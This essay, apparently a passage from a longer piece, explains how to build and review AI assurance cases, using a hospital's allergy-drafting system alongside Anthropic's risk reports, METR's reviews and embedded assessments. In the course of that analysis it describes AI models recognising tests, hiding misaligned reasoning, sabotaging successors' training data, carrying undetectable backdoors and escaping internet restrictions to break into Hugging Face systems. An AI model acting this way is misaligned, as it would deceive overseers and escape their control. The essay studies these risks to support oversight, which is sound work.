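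Their list divides evidence into seven categories: empirical, mechanistic, comparative, expert-driven, formal methods, operational data and model-based. The categories can overlap, and they do not show how strong a piece of evidence is. The list is most useful for finding gaps. The hospital has plenty of empirical evidence and almost no mechanistic evidence, because it cannot look inside a hosted model. It might also notice that three of its arguments rely on the same 3,000 drafts, so one mistake in how clinicians checked those drafts would weaken all three.

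### The hospital's case in one table

Suppose clinicians check drafts for 3,000 patients with a recorded allergy, the equivalent of about 30,000 letters for all patients, and find one omission. The hospital's case then looks like this:

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Unresolved doubt | Expires when |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system on the wards is the one the hospital tested | Dated version name, contract, daily run of fixed records | The supplier may change its serving software under the same name | The daily results shift, or the supplier announces a change |
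| Records outside the operating domain go to a doctor | Boundary tests of an ordinary program | Some notes are confusing in ways that no program checks | A ward or template changes |
| Every entry in the allergy field reaches the draft | Tests and a proof of the copying program | The field itself may be out of date | The program or the records system changes |
| The model finds reactions that only the typed notes describe | One omission in 3,000 drafts | The clinicians may have missed reactions too, and the sample may lack rare idioms | The model or instructions change, the mix of patients shifts, or a year passes |
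| The model behaves on the wards as it did in the test | Replayed discharges, run from an ordinary ward account | The model may still recognise a replay | The ward software changes |
| Nobody has tampered with the model or the notes | Supplier's security audit, planted injections | A well-made backdoor would pass every test | An incident occurs, or six months pass |

Because of that one omission, the case supports a rate of 1 in 6,300, which falls a little short of the hospital's claim of 1 in 10,000.

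Each doubt in the table is a possible defeater, a reason why a step in the argument might fail even if everything written in support of it is true. The hospital should look for defeaters before it looks for more support, preferably by asking someone who would like the project to fail. It should record in the case what it did about each defeater and how much doubt is left. For example, two clinicians made each list independently, but if they disagreed about 4% of the records before settling their differences, both probably missed a few of the same reactions.

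Small doubts add up. If *dᵢ* is the chance that sub-claim *i* is false, then the chance that all six are true is at least

$$1 - (d_1 + d_2 + \dots + d_6)$$

With 5% doubt about each of the six sub-claims, the hospital can be sure of only 70% confidence in the whole case. If the doubts are independent, the figure rises only to 74%. In practice nobody can justify a number for a sub-claim like "nobody has tampered with the model", so the calculation is mainly a warning against treating six fairly good sub-claims as a very good case. It also shows that money is better spent on halving the largest doubt than on removing a tiny one.

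### How the obstacles compound

Suppose the supplier changes its serving software without telling anyone. The 3,000 drafts, the injection tests and the backdoor scan now apply only to the old system. Any explanation the supplier gave of how the model finds allergies may no longer be true, and the hospital's ward records now mix results from two systems. Lee and colleagues list updates outside the owner's control as one reason traditional safety cases don't transfer well to AI, because the owner cannot freeze the configuration after assuring it.

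This matters most when the hospital relies on two lines of evidence to back each other up. If the tests and the supplier's explanation each have a 10% chance of being misleading, and the causes are unrelated, both mislead the hospital only 1% of the time. But if half of each risk comes from unannounced updates, which invalidate both at once, the figure is about 5%, which is half the risk of relying on either one alone.

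Other obstacles combine in similar ways. If the hospital suspects that the model recognises when it is being tested, running more tests doesn't help much. Examining the model's internals would help more, but the hospital has no access to them. Failures are rare, so evidence from the wards takes months to collect, and the supplier may withdraw that version of the model before the hospital has enough evidence.

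Fixing one problem can also make another worse. Staying with an old version keeps the allergy results valid but keeps the old version's weaknesses too. In OpenAI's tests, for example, about 18 times as many prompt injections succeeded against GPT-6 Astra's predecessor as against GPT-6 Astra. A hospital that delays the upgrade for a year to keep its allergy results valid may be accepting a larger risk of attack, and it should state this in its assurance case.

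### Anthropic's risk reports and METR's reviews

Anthropic's risk reports are the most detailed public attempts to write such cases for frontier models. They deal with catastrophes rather than clerical errors, but anyone assembling a case can learn from outsiders' detailed criticisms of them.

The series began as practice for obligations that Anthropic might later have under its own safety policy. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) assessed the risk that the company's models would act on their own, against their developers' intentions, in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe, and judged it very low but not fully negligible. The report examined nine ways this could happen, such as a model poisoning the training data of its successors. Three general claims supported the conclusion: Claude Opus 4 was unreliable at tasks requiring more than tens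 of minutes of independent work, it could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks, and it was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals.

For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared the unredacted report, a draft of its own internal review and sample data from its tests. Staff also answered a checklist of assumptions and gave interviews. METR agreed that the risk was low. Its main objection was that Opus 4 might reason about simple misaligned aims without writing anything down, so Anthropic may have been overconfident about its monitoring. METR also thought a model's weakness against jailbreaks was barely any evidence that it would fail at complex tasks. Finally, it wanted Anthropic to state in the report which evidence was critical, meaning that the conclusion would change if that evidence turned out to be wrong, which is the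 same practice as writing down defeaters.

METR's review improved the case. An earlier draft of the review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues, and the final version listed 3 significant and 9 minor ones, some of which were new. But METR relied largely on materials and statements from Anthropic's staff, and it could not publish the answers to the checklist.

The pilot also shows how quickly an argument from inability can become outdated. Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours by early 2026, so Anthropic could not simply reuse the claim about tens of minutes. When METR (2026) reviewed a sabotage report on that model in March, it again agreed that the risk was very low. But it found several sub-claims weak and relied partly on people having used the model for weeks without a major incident.

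The next case fared worse in review. Anthropic argued in its February 2026 report that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research and development. Models had by then saturated most of the tests of autonomy, and according to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, the argument rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff. Even if the 16 had been a random sample and had all given the reassuring answer, up to 17% of all staff could have disagreed with them, at 95% confidence. METR also criticised the wording of the questions and found that Anthropic had counted one missing response as a "no". Anthropic also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

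METR judged that the section did not adequately support its conclusion, but agreed with the conclusion because of later evidence. METR's own evaluations suggested that Opus 4.6 could not automate research in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported that it had. A claim can be true even if the case for it is poor, just as a hospital's allergy system can turn out to be excellent even if nobody had good reason to switch it on.

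Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) has a more elaborate structure. Its section on misalignment makes eight claims. The third is that the models are very unlikely to be severely misaligned across most situations without anyone having noticed. Four kinds of evidence support this claim: experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, an examination of the models' actual training, and tests of the models themselves. Each alone shows only that such misalignment is "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Together they can justify "very unlikely" only to the extent that they wouldn't all be wrong for the same reason. Evaluation awareness, which Anthropic lists among the limitations, could be such a reason, since it might distort the tests of both old and new models.

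In this report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low". It also disclosed a failure that The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* considered more serious. Filters meant to stop the models from helping to build biological weapons had not run on the contractor chats for about eleven months, until April 2026. Any argument that assumed the filters covered all traffic was unsound during that time, however good the filters were. The hospital makes the same kind of assumption when it relies on a doctor approving every letter, and it should check that assumption against the sending program's log.

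METR reviewed two parts of the August report with different levels of access. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had only Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they could judge its reasoning but not check its facts at the source. Anthropic could have vetoed their review or cut parts of it, but did neither. For *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR could also draw on extensive internal data from its assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR agreed that the mid-July models posed a low catastrophic risk, but found it plausible that they had already crossed an early warning threshold.

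Those two findings are compatible, because a warning threshold is supposed to be reached before the danger arrives. But a company that doesn't notice it has crossed the threshold also won't notice that its own policy now requires it to do more. METR found this with the deeper access, which suggests that access mattered, though one comparison between two different sections can't prove it.

### How access changes the evidence

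Third-party testers still do most of their work shortly before release and from outside the company. For its evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) had network access to the model for 10 business days and could see its reasoning. It relied mainly on information from Anthropic: scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview. METR did the work unpaid, and Anthropic could edit METR's text before METR approved the final version. This kind of testing can reveal surprising behaviour, but it can't show whether the company's figures are complete or how the company uses the model internally.

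Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the finished model is too late for some risks, since dangerous behaviour can occur during training or internal use. Apollo's business is evaluating models, so it stands to gain from wider access, but a recent incident supports its point. In 2026, OpenAI's models got around restrictions on internet access during internal testing and broke into Hugging Face's production systems, which tests of a later, finished model could not have prevented.

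An embedded assessor works inside the company with access similar to an employee's. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) describes the early attempts. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system that monitors Anthropic's internal agents and found several previously unknown weaknesses. But embedded assessors may still lack access to important evidence. When METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI that summer investigating the Hugging Face incident, they could not question the model involved, had no direct access to the relevant infrastructure data, and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

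The arrangements grew quickly in the autumn:

- Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR. Anthropic cannot veto the team's reports but can require narrow redactions.
- OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors in November: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to wait.
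- Six people from Apollo will spend four months looking for attempts by models to subvert the controls on them, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). OpenAI agreed that Apollo may publicly explain the limits of its work.
- Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's own alignment tests capture behaviour such as deception.

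OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that the pilot appeared much more restrictive.

Redaction weakens the evidence for everyone except the assessor, as it did with METR's acceleration assessment. It does less damage if the assessor can say that something is missing and whether it affected the conclusion. METR did this for the 2025 pilot, judging that only two kinds of redacted detail mattered to its assessment, both about differences between models. Charnock and colleagues want this kind of disclosure to be standard, along with detailed public reports at least every quarter and a rule against companies removing findings because they are unfavourable.

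Assessors may also grow too close to the people they assess. In Krywko's article, Maurice Chiodo describes auditors who get a desk, enjoy the staff drinks on Friday and find it hard to criticise their new friends. Lilian Edwards, a law professor, calls the setup "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". But Chiodo also insists that auditors need access to people, because a million documents are as useless to them as none. Anthropic requires that evaluators hold no equity in the company they assess, which addresses financial ties but not friendships. Rotating the assessors would help with the friendships, but it would remove people who have just learned how the company works.

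A good finding is also of little use if nobody acts on it. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* reviewed 449 evaluation reports from March 2023 to August 2026. It identified 179 findings of significant risk, and for 154 of them (86%) it found no publicly documented company response that was specific and proportionate. Companies may have fixed some problems quietly, so the true share without a response is probably lower, but an assurer can't count an undocumented fix as evidence.

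Ajeya Cotra of METR doubts that checking safety cases should come first. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), she argues that companies' claims about losing control of AI are too vague to verify, and that outside investigators should concentrate on producing and publishing evidence that other scientists can interpret. This is a fair criticism of a claim like "the risk is low", but it applies much less to the hospital, which has defined what counts as an omission. The hospital also gains little directly from the embedded assessors, because they are looking for sabotage and deception, not missed allergies.

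### Tailored cases and standard controls

Writing a case for each system is expensive, and a hospital might use fifty AI tools. The alternative is to apply one standard set of controls to all of them. ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI, including its policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and internal audits. Independent auditors can certify that an organisation meets them. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, published the same year, is voluntary and offers no certification. It groups the work under four headings: govern, map, measure and manage.

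Standard controls are good at catching neglected basics. For example, an auditor may discover that nobody approves changes to the model's instructions. Certificates also make suppliers easier to compare, and a small clinic that could never write an assurance case can follow the NIST framework. But the NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001 mainly concern how an organisation works. A supplier could meet every requirement of ISO/IEC 42001 and still sell a model that omits one allergy in a hundred, as long as it had assessed that risk and recorded its decision.

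A tailored case addresses the 1 in 10,000 directly, but it can still be wrong, because people who set out to argue that a system is safe tend to conclude that it is. In September 2006, a British military Nimrod aircraft that had a safety case caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found in 2009 that the safety case was full of errors, and that the people who prepared it had assumed from the start that an aircraft with 30 years of service must be safe.

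The hospital needs both standard controls and tailored assurance cases. The controls can cover its change log, staff training and supplier management for every AI tool it has. It can save tailored cases for the few tools that could seriously hurt someone, and in those cases it can cite the controls as support for sub-claims such as the one about configuration. Lee and colleagues suggest a similar combination, in which government bodies or accredited outsiders check a safety case against standards such as ISO/IEC 42001.

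### What regulators have accepted

Regulators in medicine, aviation and road transport have found ways to accept machine learning, mostly by limiting what it does and how it may change.

Medical devices have gone furthest. In April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, which examines photographs of the retina for eye disease caused by diabetes and gives a result without a doctor interpreting them. The evidence was a trial with 900 patients at 10 primary care sites, in which the software correctly identified 87.4% of patients with more than mild disease and 89.5% of those without it. The authorisation covered adults with diabetes not previously diagnosed with the disease, and the software worked with one particular camera. The FDA accepted a device that misses about one case in eight, probably because many of these patients would otherwise have had no examination. It didn't ask for an explanation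 of the network's weights or a failure rate of 1 in 10,000. Later changes to the device need a new review unless an agreed change control plan covers them.

Aviation regulators are more cautious. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 guidance covers systems that assist people or work in a team with them, but not more advanced automation. Developers have to define the operating domain, show that the training data covers it, and freeze the model before approval so that it can't keep learning in flight. The US Federal Aviation Administration's 2024 roadmap likewise treats a model that has finished learning separately from one that still learns in service. These documents describe how an applicant might make its case, but they don't mean that a large neural network can now fly an airliner.

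United Nations Regulation 157 lets an automated system drive a car on motorways where there are no pedestrians or cyclists. The maximum speed was originally 60 km/h and was later raised to 130 km/h. The driver must be ready to take over when the system signals, and if the driver doesn't respond, the car must stop safely on its own. Authorities test the car and audit the manufacturer's safety processes and documents. In the United States, by contrast, manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal standards, and states such as California issue permits for driverless operation that specify where and in what conditions the cars may run.

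A discharge system is most like the aviation examples, because a doctor makes the decisions based on its drafts. Unlike the makers of the eye software and the cars, the hospital doesn't control the model it uses.

### When the evidence falls short

The hospital wanted to claim 1 in 10,000, but its case supports only 1 in 6,300. Somebody has to decide what to do, preferably a person who did not choose the system and who wrote down the limit before seeing the result. The hospital may decide that 1 in 6,300 is acceptable, but then it has to change the claim to that figure. The easiest mistake is to call the result "close enough" and leave the claim at 1 in 10,000.

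The hospital could narrow the model's use, for example by excluding unusually long records if the one omission was in such a record. But it would have chosen that limit to fit the result, so it couldn't count the other drafts as a clean test. It would need about 3,000 new drafts from the narrower domain, all without an omission.

The hospital could also count the doctors' checks by making the claim about approved letters instead of drafts. To lower the rate from 1 in 6,300 to 1 in 10,000, doctors would have to catch at least 37% of omissions. Doctors without the source document caught only a quarter to a third of planted omissions, so the hospital should measure how well its own doctors do with the record in front of them. It could plant omissions in 200 drafts for invented patients and mix them in with the real ones. If doctors caught 120 of the 200, the hospital could be 95% confident that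 they catch at least 54%, which would lower the rate for approved letters to about 1 in 13,700. Because that rate combines two results, each with 95% confidence, the hospital could be at least 90% confident in it. The calculation assumes that doctors notice real omissions as often as planted ones, and still do in their second year with the system.

Releasing the system in stages, starting with one ward where clinicians check every draft, limits the harm while the hospital learns more. The hospital should agree in advance when it will stop using the system. Suppose the system drafts 100 letters a day, and the rule is to stop if two omissions occur within 30 days. If the true rate is 1 in 10,000, this happens by chance in about 4% of 30-day periods. If the rate has risen to 1 in 1,000, the rule stops the system within 30 days about 80% of the time. The rule works only while someone is looking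 for omissions, so once clinicians go back to checking a sample, the hospital needs longer periods or a stricter rule.

Refusing to use the system is sometimes right, but it can also leave patients at greater risk. If doctors who write letters alone omit an allergy from 1 letter in 200, a hospital with 36,500 discharges a year sends out about 180 letters with that error. If the rate with the system is 1 in 6,300, it would send out about 6. Those figures would give the hospital a strong reason to go ahead with the weaker claim, provided it had counted the doctors' omissions as strictly as the model's.

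The hospital can't make such a comparison if the supplier won't say which model is answering, or if nobody checks the letters after the launch. In either case, the hospital can't know its rate, and it should keep writing letters by hand until it can.
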